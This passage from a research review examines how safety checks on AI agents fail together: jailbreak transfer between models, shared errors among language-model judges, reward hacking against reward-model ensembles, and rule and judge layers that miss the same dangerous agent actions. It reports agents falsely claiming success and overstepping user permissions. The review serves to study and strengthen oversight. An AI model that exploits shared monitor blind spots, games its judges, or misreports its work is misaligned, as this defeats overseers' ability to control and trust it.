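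The measured transfer rate can also depend heavily on what counts as success. *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* (2026) tested attacks developed on one generation of Google's Gemma models against the other generations. The attacks produced harmful content 1.4% to 7.9% of the time, compared with 12.3% to 33.7% on the generation they were made for. An earlier version of the paper counted every reply that was not a refusal as a success, which gave transfer rates of 14% to 52%.

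A transfer rate also needs a baseline, because an input that beats two checks might have beaten the second without being modified. Xu and colleagues avoided this problem by using only files that both detectors originally caught. Alotaibi and Ahmed warn that uniformly high rates between defences need not mean that attacks transfer, since the attacker may never have had to adapt to those defences.

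### What predicts transfer

Using checks from different vendors doesn't reliably prevent transfer. In the hijacking competition, one attack template, with only minor changes, worked on nine models from several developers and in 21 of the 41 scenarios. Attacks also don't always transfer between models from the same vendor. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) found that models from one provider tended to have similar weaknesses, but attacks rarely transferred between generations of Gemma.

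Using different architectures doesn't reliably prevent transfer either. PDFrate and Hidost use different learning algorithms and had different training data, yet 78% of the files that evaded Hidost also evaded PDFrate. The image guards' different encoders did seem to prevent transfer, but only for an attack tuned to the internal workings of one encoder. An attack that relies on persuasive wording doesn't depend on those internal workings.

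Robustness is a better guide to which attacks will transfer between language models, since attacks on strong models usually work on weaker ones, but it would have been misleading for the PDF detectors. Hidost missed far more unaltered malware than PDFrate and took less time to evade, yet the attacks on Hidost were the ones that transferred.

A more direct approach is to measure how similarly two models process the same text. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) did this for 20 open models in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, a study of prompts designed to make a model answer harmful requests (jailbreaks). They gave each model 10,000 harmless prompts and recorded which ones it represented internally as close to each other. Two models count as similar if they group the prompts in similar ways.

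They then tested every model on 10,329 jailbreak prompts. The more similar two models were, the better a jailbreak's strength on one predicted its success on the other. A jailbreak was also more likely to transfer to the second model if it worked consistently on the first.

To test whether similarity causes transfer, Angell and colleagues trained three models to imitate the harmless answers of models from other developers. This made each model more similar to the one it imitated and increased transfer between them, even though the training included none of the other model's answers to harmful requests. A judge trained on another model's answers might therefore acquire some of that model's weaknesses, even if different companies built the two.

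Similarity is more useful for ruling out a pair of checks than for approving one. None of the highly similar pairs had weak transfer, but some of the dissimilar pairs had strong transfer. To find out whether a dissimilar pair shares a weakness, a defender still has to test each check against attacks made for the other.

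## Do language models share the errors of the models that judge them?

An agent and its judge can fail together even without an attack, because a judge that would have made the same mistake as the agent is unlikely to flag it. Researchers have mostly measured shared mistakes with multiple-choice questions, where it is easy to tell whether two models chose the same wrong answer.

### Choosing the same wrong answer

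Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared more than 350 models, mainly using answers from two public leaderboards. For each pair of models, they looked at the questions that both got wrong. On Stanford's Helm leaderboard, with 71 models and 14,042 questions, the two models chose the same wrong answer to 60% of these questions on average. Each question has three wrong options, so two models picking among them at random would agree 33% of the time. On a Hugging Face leaderboard with 349 models, the average was 42%. Most of its questions have ten options, so random picks would agree only about 13% of the time.

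Random picking is a weak baseline, though, because question writers try to make wrong options tempting. Even two students who had never met would often choose the same wrong option.

The agreement rate matters most for a judge that answers each question itself and approves only answers that match its own. Suppose such a judge also errs on half of the questions the agent gets wrong. If the two models give the same wrong answer 60% of the time when both err, the judge approves 30% of the agent's wrong answers. If they picked wrong options at random, it would approve 17%.

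Kim and colleagues then looked at which pairs of models agreed most. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, sharing a developer raised agreement by 6.6 percentage points and sharing a base architecture raised it by 7.6. On Helm, sharing a developer raised it by only 2.2 points. Two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed more often than two average models did, by about 13 points on Helm and 5 points on the Hugging Face leaderboard. One pair on Helm, from Google and the company Writer, agreed on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, though Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between the two. A defender who buys from two vendors could therefore still end up with two nearly identical models.

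More accurate models can give the same wrong answer less often overall, even if they agree more often when both are wrong. If two weak models both miss the same 20% of questions and give the same wrong answer to half of those, they share a wrong answer on 10% of all questions. If two strong models both miss the same 5% and give the same wrong answer to 80% of those, they share a wrong answer on 4% of all questions.

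Kim and colleagues also used the best model from each developer as the answer key for grading the others. Each judge overstated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it had made the same mistake. Some judges especially overstated the accuracy of models from their own developer. The judges also understated the accuracy of stronger models, because they marked correct answers as wrong on questions they had gotten wrong themselves.

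### CAPA and favouritism

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, developed a measure of shared mistakes called CAPA, short for Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement:

CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Observed agreement is the probability that two models give the same answer, averaged over all questions. It uses the probability each model assigns to each option, so two models that narrowly prefer different options still count as fairly similar. Chance agreement is the level two unrelated models with the same accuracy would reach if they spread their errors evenly over the wrong options.

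Suppose two models each get half of a set of four-option questions right. If they were unrelated, they would both be right 25% of the time and choose the same wrong option about 8% of the time, so they would agree 33% of the time by chance. If they actually agree 60% of the time, they exceed chance by 27 percentage points out of a possible 67, which gives a CAPA of 0.4. A CAPA of 0 means they agree no more than unrelated models would, and 1 means they always give the same answer.

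Goel and colleagues used CAPA to test whether judges favour models that resemble them. Nine judges marked the written answers of 39 models as right or wrong, without seeing the correct answers. The judges consistently gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, and the correlation between similarity and score averaged 0.84.

Similar models may also be more accurate, so Goel and colleagues controlled for accuracy. The correlation fell to between 0.35 and 0.65 across the nine judges but remained significant for each. For example, a large Qwen model judged 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct but only 67% of a large Llama model's, although the Llama model was more accurate on multiple-choice versions of the questions (51% to 41%). Stopping a model from judging its own work is therefore not enough to avoid this bias.

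They also calculated CAPA for 130 models on two benchmarks. They sorted the models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with models from other developers in the same group. Similarity rose with accuracy, and question difficulty explained little of this trend. The trend was stronger among models trained to follow instructions.

The trend is a reason for caution, but Goel and colleagues could not show what causes it, or that similarity itself causes the favouritism. Showing causation would require making a model less similar to others without making it less capable. In their study of jailbreaks, Angell and colleagues instead made one model more similar to another by training it to imitate the other, and jailbreak transfer also increased.

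### Answering and judging are different skills

A judge can also let a mistake through because it judges badly, even if it could have answered the question correctly. Lin, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do Before You Judge*, tested 11 judge models on 21 tasks and found that models that answered better overall usually judged better too. On individual questions, however, whether a judge could answer correctly was only weakly related to whether it judged another model's answer correctly. Whether the answer under review was right mattered more, because the judges were biased towards approval. On average, the share of answers they called correct was 11 to 22 percentage points higher than the share that were correct.

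Lin and colleagues found that having the judge answer first, and use its own answer as a reference, strengthened the link between how well a model answers questions and how well it judges answers. A developer can then choose a good judge more easily, by picking the model that answers best. But this method also makes the judge work more like the answer keys in Kim and colleagues' experiment, which counted a wrong answer as correct whenever they contained the same mistake.

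When the same model is both agent and judge, it may not apply the same standards in both roles. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (Mancoridis and Hitzig, 2026) tested this in ten models, using 491 concepts. In each test, a model produced something with a given property, such as a valid example of a concept, and then judged whether its own output had that property. Average agreement ranged from 0.60 to 0.91 on the six tests about examples and properties, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. In one case, Gemini 2.5 listed attributes of a football pitch's six-yard line and then rejected its own list.

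Mancoridis and Hitzig found that the more consistent models repeated more of the medical mistakes that clinicians had confirmed, even after controlling for medical knowledge. A model that misunderstands a concept in the same way when answering and when judging will approve its own mistake.

That explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is limited. The link held across the ten models, but within each model, consistency on a concept did not predict mistakes on that concept. A general tendency to say yes could also make a model look consistent. And the medical data recorded whether models made the mistakes, not whether they overlooked them when reviewing.

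### How many votes does a panel have?

One response to an unreliable judge is to ask several. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven developers to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The correct label for each of the 1,000 sentence pairs was the majority view of 100 people.

Kohli expressed the result as a number of effective votes, meaning how many independent judges would be worth as much as the panel:

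effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × average correlation)

With nine judges (k = 9) and an average correlation of 0.39 between their errors, the panel has 2.2 effective votes. At that correlation, adding more judges could not raise the total above about 2.6.

The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the pairs; if their errors were independent, fewer than one such pair would be expected. When all nine gave the same label, it was wrong 9% of the time. More sophisticated vote weighting helped little.

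Effective votes describe averages and majority votes, so they don't directly give the miss rate of a stack under the any-alarm rule, but Kohli's figures allow a rough comparison. Each judge was wrong on 32% of the pairs on average, and all nine were wrong on the same 5.1%. Two independent judges with that individual error rate would both be wrong on about 10.5% of the pairs, and three would all be wrong on about 3.4%. By this measure, too, the nine judges are equivalent to between two and three independent ones.

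Choosing judges from different developers barely reduced the correlation between them. Each of the three most correlated pairs combined models from different developers, including Claude with Gemini and GPT-4o with Claude. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the average correlation to 0.46.

Kohli found that shared difficulty, measured by how much people disagreed about a sentence pair, explained only a small part of the panel's shortfall. But a pair can be hard for language models even when people agree about it. The result therefore doesn't rule out the difficulty model, in which separately built programs fail together because some inputs are hard for all of them.

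Larger panels have given similar results. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, found that 32 judges amounted to 2.0 to 2.2 effective votes on the same kind of task, and 1.7 when judging whether comments were toxic. Other definitions of effective votes gave up to 6.5, because they also count differences in how the judges depart from human opinion.

Li and colleagues then looked for better panels of five or seven judges. In every case, they could improve on a panel of the most accurate judges by replacing one or two of them with less accurate judges. This made the errors more diverse and the majority vote 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points more accurate. They chose and scored the panels on the same items, so the gain might be smaller on new items. Still, the result fits the finding of Littlewood and colleagues that the best pair of methods need not include the best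 individual method.

A panel with few effective votes can still be useful. In *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of product labels for online shops, a panel of 21 model and prompt combinations provided only about 2.6 effective votes but did better than any of its members. The average correlation was 0.53 between judges from the same model family and 0.34 between judges from different families. In this study, adding a different model family helped more than adding another prompt for the same model.

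### What benchmark errors can tell a defender

These results are good evidence against assuming that models from different developers fail independently, but much weaker evidence about how often an agent and its judge would both let an attack through.

The difference between a judge's misses and its false alarms matters for security. Kohli's correlation treats all wrong labels alike, but two judges might share most of their false alarms and few of their misses, or the reverse. A judge's instructions also affect both kinds of error, since a developer can tell the judge to block anything doubtful.

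Some benchmark errors may not be real mistakes. If an answer key is wrong, every model that knows the right answer appears to make the same error. Kohli's labels record majority opinion on sentences that people often read differently. Such disagreement can't fully explain the shared errors, since the panel had only 2.7 effective votes even on pairs where at least 80% of people agreed.

Benchmarks also contain no attacker. Like the two PDF detectors that Xu and colleagues tested, two models could share few errors on ordinary inputs and still fail on the same attack, such as a manipulative email. A low error correlation on a benchmark therefore doesn't prove that the pair is safe, although a high one is still a warning.

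### Retrying until the judge approves

Even without an attacker, an agent that keeps trying until its judge approves is in effect searching for the judge's mistakes. Suppose a judge approves 90% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones. If half of the agent's answers are right, 45% of all its answers are right and approved, and 5% are wrong and approved, so one in ten approved answers is wrong.

If only 5% of the agent's answers are right, 4.5% of all answers are right and approved, and 9.5% are wrong and approved. So about 68% of approved answers are wrong, although the judge is just as accurate as before. The table shows how each agent's task ends if the agent stops at the first approval.

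| Agent's answers | Tries allowed | Right answer approved | Wrong answer approved | Nothing approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% right | 1 | 45% | 5% | 50% |
| 50% right | No limit | 90% | 10% | 0% |
| 5% right | 1 | 4.5% | 9.5% | 86% |
| 5% right | 10 | 25% | 53% | 22% |
| 5% right | No limit | 32% | 68% | 0% |

Retrying after a rejection leads to more approvals of both right and wrong answers. For the weaker agent, unlimited tries raise the chance of ending with an approved wrong answer from 9.5% to 68%. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) points out that more retries make an agent less likely to give up but don't make an accepted result more reliable. Making accepted results more reliable requires a better agent or a better check.

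A second judge can be a better check if it makes different errors from the first. If both judges must approve an answer and their errors are unrelated, the share of the weaker agent's approved answers that are wrong drops from 68% to 19%. If their errors have a correlation of 0.4, about the average in Kohli's panel, the share drops only to 51%. Asking the same judge twice would probably help even less, because repeated verdicts on the same answer are not independent (*Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, 2026).

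Errors also build up in longer tasks. *Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (2026) analyses an agent that retries each step until a check accepts it. If one accepted step in ten is wrong, a chain of ten steps contains at least one wrong step 65% of the time.

Retrying is fairly safe when the judge rarely approves wrong answers and the number of tries is small. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* proves that wrong approvals lower the success rate by at most the number of tries times the judge's average rate of approving wrong answers. With ten tries and a judge that approves one wrong answer in a thousand, the loss is at most one percentage point.

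### Code that passes the tests

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan measured this effect in programming in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024). At the time, many researchers hoped that a weak model could match a strong one by producing many solutions and keeping one that passed a check. Stroebl and colleagues used ordinary software tests as the check, then ran a much larger set of hidden tests on the programs that passed.

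The weaker the model, the larger the share of its passing programs that were wrong. For some models, even unlimited attempts would not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o, then a leading model. The tests never rejected a correct program, so this limit was caused entirely by incorrect programs that passed.

The share of wrong programs among those that passed also rose with the number of tries, even though each try was independent of the last. The models solved easy tasks within a few tries, so later tries went mostly to hard tasks, where a passing program was more likely to be wrong. If a wrong program did four times as much harm as a correct one did good, the best number of tries was five or fewer for the four models in that comparison. For the weakest models and the most harmful mistakes, it was better not to try at all.

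The models in that study are now old, and it covered only short programming tasks, but the limit doesn't depend on either. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) uses the same principle to compare many pairings of models. With unlimited tries, accuracy approaches the judge's precision, which is the share of approved answers that are right.

Better agents produce fewer wrong answers, but their wrong answers may be harder to catch. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026) tested judges on code changes that 35 agents wrote for real software problems. Among failed changes for the same problem, the judges were more likely to approve those from more capable agents. The correlation between an agent's success rate and a judge's tendency to approve its failed changes was between 0.76 and 0.87 for the three judges reported.

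This fits Stroebl and colleagues' finding that weak models have more wrong programs among those that pass. If an agent is right 90% of the time, and a judge approves 90% of its right answers and 30% of its wrong ones, fewer than 4% of the approved answers are wrong. The figure for the weak agent is 68%, even though the judge misses three times the share of the strong agent's mistakes. But a miss rate measured on an older agent's mistakes could be much too low for its successor. The study can't show that greater capability causes the judges to miss more, because it compared existing agents rather than changing one.

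Retrying seems to work better with strict checks. In *Self-Designed Evaluators and Warm Memory for Long-Horizon Agents* (2026), agents wrote their own checks for customer service and app-based tasks. In one set of runs, these checks passed 6% to 64% of tasks, depending on the setting, although the agents had succeeded on 66% to 90%. They rejected a lot of good work but rarely passed bad work. With a recalibrated version, retrying helped most in the setting where the checks passed bad work least often, raising the success rate there by 4.6 percentage points.

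Checking the outcome may help more than adding another judge that reads the agent's account of it. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) studied agents that report success when the task has failed, for example by announcing a refund that never happened. In one benchmark, these false reports occurred in 3% of cases in settings where an independent process could verify the agent's actions, compared with 44% to 52% in the other settings. The settings probably differed in other ways, so verification may not explain the whole gap.

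### Training a model to please several judges

Developers also use judges to train models, which is a much stronger form of selection than retrying. A reward model is a judge trained on people's preferences to score answers, and a language model is then trained to get higher scores. The language model may learn to exploit errors in the reward model instead of giving better answers, which researchers call reward hacking.

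Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, tested whether combining several reward models prevents this. They trained five base models that differed only in their random starting point and sample of training text, then turned each into five reward models, again varying the random start. All 25 were about equally accurate on ordinary examples, but they disagreed much more about the output of a language model optimised for one of them. They disagreed most when they were built on different base models.

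That disagreement is useful because an answer that exploits one reward model's mistake may get a low score from another. In one test, a language model wrote several summaries and one or more reward models picked the best. A larger reward model preferred the chosen summary to the original model's output 85.3% of the time when one reward model picked, 87.3% when five with the same base model picked, and 90% when five with different base models picked. Using reward models that differed from the earliest stage of training therefore helped more than using ones that diverged later.

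But the ensembles did not end reward hacking, because their members shared some mistakes. When Eisenstein and colleagues trained an assistant to be helpful, roughly 50% of its answers took list form, compared with about 8% in the preference data. Summaries doubled in length when training rewarded quality, and became shorter and less specific when it rewarded factual accuracy. All the reward models in each ensemble favoured these habits, so no disagreement lowered the score. Even using the lowest of the five scores, which resembles the any-alarm rule, generally worked less well than using an average or median.

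The reward models were small by current standards, but later theory supports the result. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) shows that as an ensemble of reward models grows, training approaches the behaviour that the ensemble's average score favours. Averaging cancels out the members' individual errors but keeps any bias they share, and the language model learns that bias.

Training can also pass on a judge's false alarms. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026) found that the judging errors most likely to spread to new questions were systematic rejections of right answers. When judges doubted the same kind of answer, the trained model learned to refuse to give that kind of answer, and a jury of several judges did not prevent this.

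## Do checks on an agent's actions fail independently when nobody is attacking?

Benchmark questions give only indirect evidence about a stack that guards an agent. Yang tested such a stack directly on 1,119 examples of actions an agent might propose, such as shell commands and database queries. Of these, 560 were dangerous enough that a check should block them. Yang ran five checks on every action: one layer of 174 fixed rules and four language-model judges, three from Anthropic and one from OpenAI.

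One of the Anthropic judges missed 59 of the 560 dangerous actions, or 10.5%, and the rules missed 13.4%. If their misses were unrelated, about eight actions would get past both, and seven did. A second Anthropic judge also missed 10.5%. If its misses were unrelated to the first judge's, about six actions would get past both judges, but 29 did, nearly five times as many. The rules were slightly less accurate than the second judge but caught more of the first judge's 59 misses, 52 compared with 30.

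A likely reason is that rules and judges rely on different signs of danger. Each rule searches the text of an action for a fixed pattern. *AgentTrust* (Yang, 2026), an earlier report on the same rules, distinguishes threats that a pattern can identify from threats that depend on intent. For example, a program can use the same kind of network request to send usage statistics or stolen data, so a pattern that blocks the theft also blocks the harmless request. A judge can consider what the program is sending and where.

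Judges have the opposite weakness and may fail to apply a simple rule consistently. In *Claw-Eval* (2026), a grading system that included fixed checks found 27 safety violations in records of agents' work. A language-model judge missed 12 of them, even though it had the full transcripts and the grading system's source code, and it sometimes explained away what the agent had done. Giving it the complete logs as well didn't help.

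### Counting equivalent layers

Yang expresses the value of a stack as the number of independent checks that would let through the same share of dangerous actions:

equivalent layers = ln(joint miss rate) / ln(g)

Here ln is the natural logarithm and g is the geometric mean of the individual miss rates, which for two checks is the square root of their product. The two Anthropic judges each miss 10.5%, so g is also 10.5%, and their joint miss rate is 5.2%. Dividing the logarithm of the joint rate (−2.96) by the logarithm of g (−2.25) gives 1.32 layers. For the rules and the first judge, g is 11.9% and the joint miss rate is 1.25%, which gives 2.06 layers.

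In these examples, an action counts as caught if a check sends it to a human for review. The table uses a stricter definition, under which an action counts as caught only if a check blocks it.

| Stack | Dangerous actions let through, out of 560 | Equivalent layers |
|---|---|---|
| Two judges | 27 to 53 | 1.22 to 1.44 |
| Three Anthropic judges | 32 | 1.46 |
| All four judges | 19 | 1.65 |
| Rules and one judge | 7 to 14 | 1.86 to 2.09 |
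| Rules and all four judges | 2 | 2.77 |

The rules with any single judge let through fewer dangerous actions than all four judges together. That result depends on what counts as a catch, because the four judges let through only five actions if review counts. The difference between a pair of judges and the rules plus one judge depends less on this choice. With review as a catch, two judges are worth 1.21 to 1.57 layers, and the rules plus a judge are worth 1.80 to 2.13. The last row of the table is a rough estimate because it is based on only two actions.

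The count can be misleading when one check is much weaker than the other. If one check misses 5% of dangerous actions and another misses 50%, including everything the first misses, the second adds nothing, but the formula still gives 1.6 layers. Yang therefore reports the lowest possible value for each pair. In the full set of 560 actions, this minimum is at most 1.09 for the rules plus a judge and 1.17 for two judges, so unequal miss rates don't explain the gap between the two pairs.

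Equivalent layers also differ from the effective votes in Kohli's study of judge panels. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found that ten judges provided about as much information as 3.5 independent ones. That figure concerns how much to trust a panel's consensus, while equivalent layers depend only on the dangerous actions that every check lets through.

### What one more check adds

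Using judges from different vendors helped little. Under the stricter definition, pairs of the OpenAI judge and an Anthropic one were worth 1.34 to 1.44 layers, compared with 1.22 to 1.32 for two Anthropic judges. This small advantage is doubtful because the OpenAI verdicts came from an older collection with no record of the exact model version. Yang then tested a DeepSeek judge on 431 of the dangerous actions and recorded which model answered each request. Its pairs with the other judges were worth 1.26 to 1.34 layers, compared with 1.83 for its pair with the rules.

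Rules were much better than a fourth judge at catching what three judges had missed. Under the stricter definition, the three judges let through 19 to 32 dangerous actions, depending on which three Yang combined. The rules caught 17 to 28 of these, and the fourth judge caught 0 to 13.

However, more accurate rules did not make the stack more secure. An extra pack of rules for cloud services cut the rule layer's miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%, but when Yang combined the improved rules with any three judges, the stack let through exactly the same actions as before. Nearly all the newly caught actions came from one collection, and all four judges had already caught every one of those. The new rules covered more commands that look dangerous, which judges are good at spotting anyway.

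By contrast, a crude list of 50 patterns missed 85.7% of dangerous actions on its own but caught two or three that three judges had let through. A check's own miss rate can therefore be a poor predictor of how much it adds to a stack. The cloud pack result comes from fewer than 20 newly caught actions, so it doesn't show that better rules never help a stack.

Each added check also brings false alarms. An earlier report on the rule layer, also titled *AgentTrust* (2026), tested the rules with a DeepSeek judge as a second opinion. On 630 actions, adding the judge cut the miss rate from 6.4% to 0.3% but raised the false-alarm rate from 2.1% to 4.8%. The judge alone had a rate of 3.2%, so the combined false-alarm rate was close to the sum of the rules' rate and the judge's rate.

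A layer that is poorly suited to its job causes more false alarms. *Parallax* (2026) describes a gate for agent actions that blocked none of 50 legitimate actions in its default setting and 18 of them with every layer switched on. One classifier caused 14 of the 18 false alarms. Its developers had trained it to recognise planted instructions in text, not to assess commands and file operations.

### When a check defers to a human

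The OpenAI judge sent 47 of the 560 dangerous actions to human review, while no other check sent more than 17. Yang found that counting review as a catch reversed five conclusions, each time in favour of this judge.

| Measurement | Review counts as a catch | Review counts as a miss |
|---|---|---|
| The OpenAI judge's own miss rate | 1.4% | 9.8% |
| Correlation of its misses with other judges' | 0.15 to 0.25 | at least 0.33 |
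| Comparisons in which rules plus a judge clearly beat two judges | 6 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Extra dangerous actions it catches behind the other three judges | 21 | 13 |
| Equivalent layers when paired with another judge | 1.40 to 1.57 | 1.34 to 1.44 |

The OpenAI judge looks far more accurate than the others, and less likely to share their mistakes, if sending an action to human review counts as a catch, but it looks ordinary if that counts as a miss. The right choice depends on how often the human reviewer would stop the action, and Yang had no data on that.

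In an experiment that Anthropic published in August 2026, a research firm had 1,053 paid professional testers work on coding tasks and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected it 13.6% of the time, while the judge in Claude Code blocked 89% of the same commands. If human reviewers did no better on the 47 actions from the OpenAI judge, they would stop about six. That judge's miss rate would then be 8.7%, much closer to the strict figure than to the generous one.

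In the same experiment, adding a person to Claude Code's judge lowered the miss rate only from 11.0% to 10.4%, because the testers caught so few of the commands. The judge missed 116 commands and the testers stopped six of those, so 110 got past both. About 100 would have done so if the judge and the testers had missed commands independently, so their misses were close to independent.

People may do better when a judge escalates only a few actions. The testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. They also worked in a test environment, where a mistake could not damage their own projects. Anthropic was evaluating its own product.

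In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) simulated this trade-off with 125 agent actions and a reviewer who was fully reliable for the first 25 reviews and then got steadily worse. Sending every action for review let 57% of the dangerous ones through, while sending only the riskiest 64% of actions let 42% through. These results follow from the assumed fatigue and don't measure real reviewers, but they show how extra escalations can weaken a human check.

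### How far the result extends

Nobody tried to get past the checks in Yang's experiment, and the rules and judges might be much easier to beat together if somebody did. For example, an attacker who knows the rules can look for a harmful action that matches none of them.

Even without an attacker, the study did not establish that rules and judges fail independently. The median correlation between their misses was 0.014, compared with 0.43 for pairs of judges. But few dangerous actions got past both the rules and a judge, so the study could not rule out a moderate correlation. Before running the formal test, Yang chose a standard for independence: a miss by the rules should change the odds of a miss by the judge by less than a factor of two. The data did not confirm this for any of the four pairs of rules and judge. All four met a looser standard, but so did a pair of judges whose misses were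 clearly related, so meeting it is weak evidence of independence.

The rules also had an advantage on most of the test actions, which came from three collections. Yang's project had tuned the rules on one collection and patched them after they missed cases in another, and they missed about 6% of the dangerous actions in each. In the third, which covers areas such as cloud services that the standard rules were not designed for, they missed 52.9% (46 of 87). A layer with that miss rate stops only about half of the dangerous actions that a judge lets through, even if its misses are unrelated to the judge's.

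That collection may still be easier than real use. It excludes 31 of the original 224 actions because a human reviewer disagreed with the label. With only 87 dangerous actions, it is also too small to show by itself that rules add more than a second judge does.

Yang also tested the rules and the Anthropic judges on 558 risky commands collected by another team. Every check missed most of them. The overlap between the rules' misses and each judge's was about halfway between independence and complete overlap, while two judges' misses overlapped almost completely. The rules still complemented a judge better than another judge did, but multiplying the miss rates would have underestimated how often both checks missed the same command.

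It is unclear why the judges miss the same actions. Separate checks will fail together if some cases are harder than others, as Eckhardt and Lee showed for software. Yang estimated each action's difficulty from how many of the other checks missed it. Difficulty explained between 31.8% and 61.8% of the judges' excess overlap, depending on which checks went into the estimate and how reviews were counted. The rest could come from similar training, or from difficulty this method doesn't detect. Disguised commands don't seem to be the cause, because if anything they got past two judges together less often than plain ones.

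While Yang was collecting the verdicts, an older model, Opus 4.8, answered 50 of the 112 batches of requests meant for one of the judges, Claude Opus 5. In 36 of these batches, the only sign of the swap was the model name recorded with each reply. The swap affected 79% of the dangerous actions in the unfamiliar collection but only 32% in the one that Yang's project had used for tuning, so differences in this judge's results between the two collections partly reflected the change of model.

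Yang therefore repeated the test with fixed versions of the three Anthropic models. Some miss rates changed a lot. With review counted as a catch, Claude Sonnet 5 had missed 95 dangerous actions, but the older Sonnet 4.6 missed only 21. Under the stricter definition, two judges were still worth only 1.20 to 1.37 layers, while the rules plus a judge were worth 1.88 to 2.18. The advantage of combining rules with a judge is therefore better supported than any one judge's miss rate.

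### Information that every check lacks

Yang's checks received only the text of each action, without the user's request or information about what a program would do when it ran. If an action's harm depends on that missing information, rules and judges can easily fail together.

*Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026; led by a different Yang) tested requests that leave out part of what the user wants to forbid. For example, a user might ask an agent to delete old test files without saying that colleagues' files are off limits. Claude Code, Codex and a third coding agent, Qwen Code, together proposed 143 actions that went beyond what the test's answer key allowed. Claude Code's own judge approved 54% of its agent's actions in this group, Codex's approved 93% and Qwen Code's approved 80%. In 132 of the 143 cases,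 neither the request nor the agent's tool results mentioned the rule that the action broke.

The researchers then had nine models judge the same actions using the same procedure. On average, the models missed 58% of the forbidden actions with the original requests and 9% when the requests stated the missing rule. The false alarm rate also fell, from 25% to 9%. In the products, switching to a stronger judge did not reliably improve results.

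The agents and their judges lacked the same information. When Yang and colleagues stated the rules in the requests and ran the tasks again, the agents proposed no forbidden actions in 384 runs. Leaving out the rules had caused both the agents' mistakes and most of the judges' failures to catch them. The test used deliberately ambiguous requests, so it can't show how often this happens in ordinary work. When it does, asking the user for the missing information may help more than adding a judge.

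Judges also misread permission in real use. Anthropic tested Claude Code's judge on 52 actions in which the agent had overstepped while working for the company's employees. In most of the misses the company examined, the judge recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. The judge's fast first stage missed 6.6% of the actions. The slower second stage, which has the same information, raised the miss rate to 17% while cutting false alarms on ordinary actions from 8.5% to 0.4%.

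Incomplete input can make very different models fail in the same way. *Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents* (Beno, 2026) tested decision models, which return probabilities for a list of questions instead of writing text. In one test, Beno cut 20 very long actions to their first 16 kilobytes. Ten models had detected every danger in the full versions, but all ten detected only 65.2% in the shortened ones. Switching between these models would not have recovered the missing text.

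Using a different kind of model as a second check doesn't guarantee different errors. Yang tested only chat models as judges, but *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that decision models and chat models made many of the same mistakes when grading work against a rubric. Nobody has shown whether this also holds for dangerous actions.

Some actions never reach a judge. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026) reports an outside test of Claude Code in which 36.8% of actions fell outside what its judge reviews. A second judge at the same point would miss all of these actions too.

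A check can also have the full text of a command and still lack the information needed to predict its effect. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a command that cleans up and rebuilds a software project. The project's own files determine what the cleaning step deletes, which could be temporary files in one project and the source code in another. Any rule or judge that receives only the command gets the same input in both cases, so it can't block the harmful one without also blocking the harmless one.

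Wu and colleagues built 102 tasks in which an ordinary-looking tool deletes or overwrites a file it should leave alone. Each task had a twin in which the same command ran a harmless version of the tool. Six existing safety systems, including Claude Code's judge, let between 35.3% and 94.1% of the dangerous tasks end in harm. The researchers' own system, Caper, runs each command in a sandbox and gives a judge a report of what the command did. If the judge objects, Caper restores the earlier state. Caper let 7.8% of the dangerous tasks end in harm and blocked 1.0% of the harmless twins.

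On a broader set of 682 tasks, Caper's advantage was smaller, with harm in 6.7% of tasks compared with 14.8% to 21.2% for the other systems. Caper can't undo anything that happens outside the sandbox, so it ran the commands without network access. An agent that has to send an email or update a live database would still need a check that can approve or block the action before it takes effect.

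## How much of a layered defence survives an attacker who adapts to it?

Yang tested checks on a fixed set of actions, so nobody rewrote an action after a check blocked it. An early test of combined defences against an adaptive attacker came from image classification, where a change too small for people to notice can make a neural network mislabel a picture. In *Adversarial Example Defenses*, He, Wei and colleagues (2017) asked whether several weak defences against such changes could add up to a strong one.

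### Three combined defences for image classifiers

They attacked three combinations, using handwritten digits and small photographs, and assumed that the attacker knew every detail of the defence.

The first combination, called feature squeezing, runs a classifier on the original image, a version with fewer colours and a smoothed version. It flags the image if the three results differ too much. Its designers expected the two simplified versions to complement each other, because reducing colours removes small changes to many pixels and smoothing removes large changes to a few. They measured an accuracy of 99.7% against attacks that ignored the defence.

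The second combines a general classifier with specialists that each handle only some categories, on the theory that no single image could fool them all. The third applies the any-alarm rule to three detectors that separate research teams built.

All three combinations failed. They forced the attacker to change the images more, but the altered images still looked normal. On the digits, beating feature squeezing took changes 23% larger than beating its stronger component alone. The specialists raised the necessary change by 81% compared with an ordinary classifier, and the three detectors raised it by 60% on the photographs.

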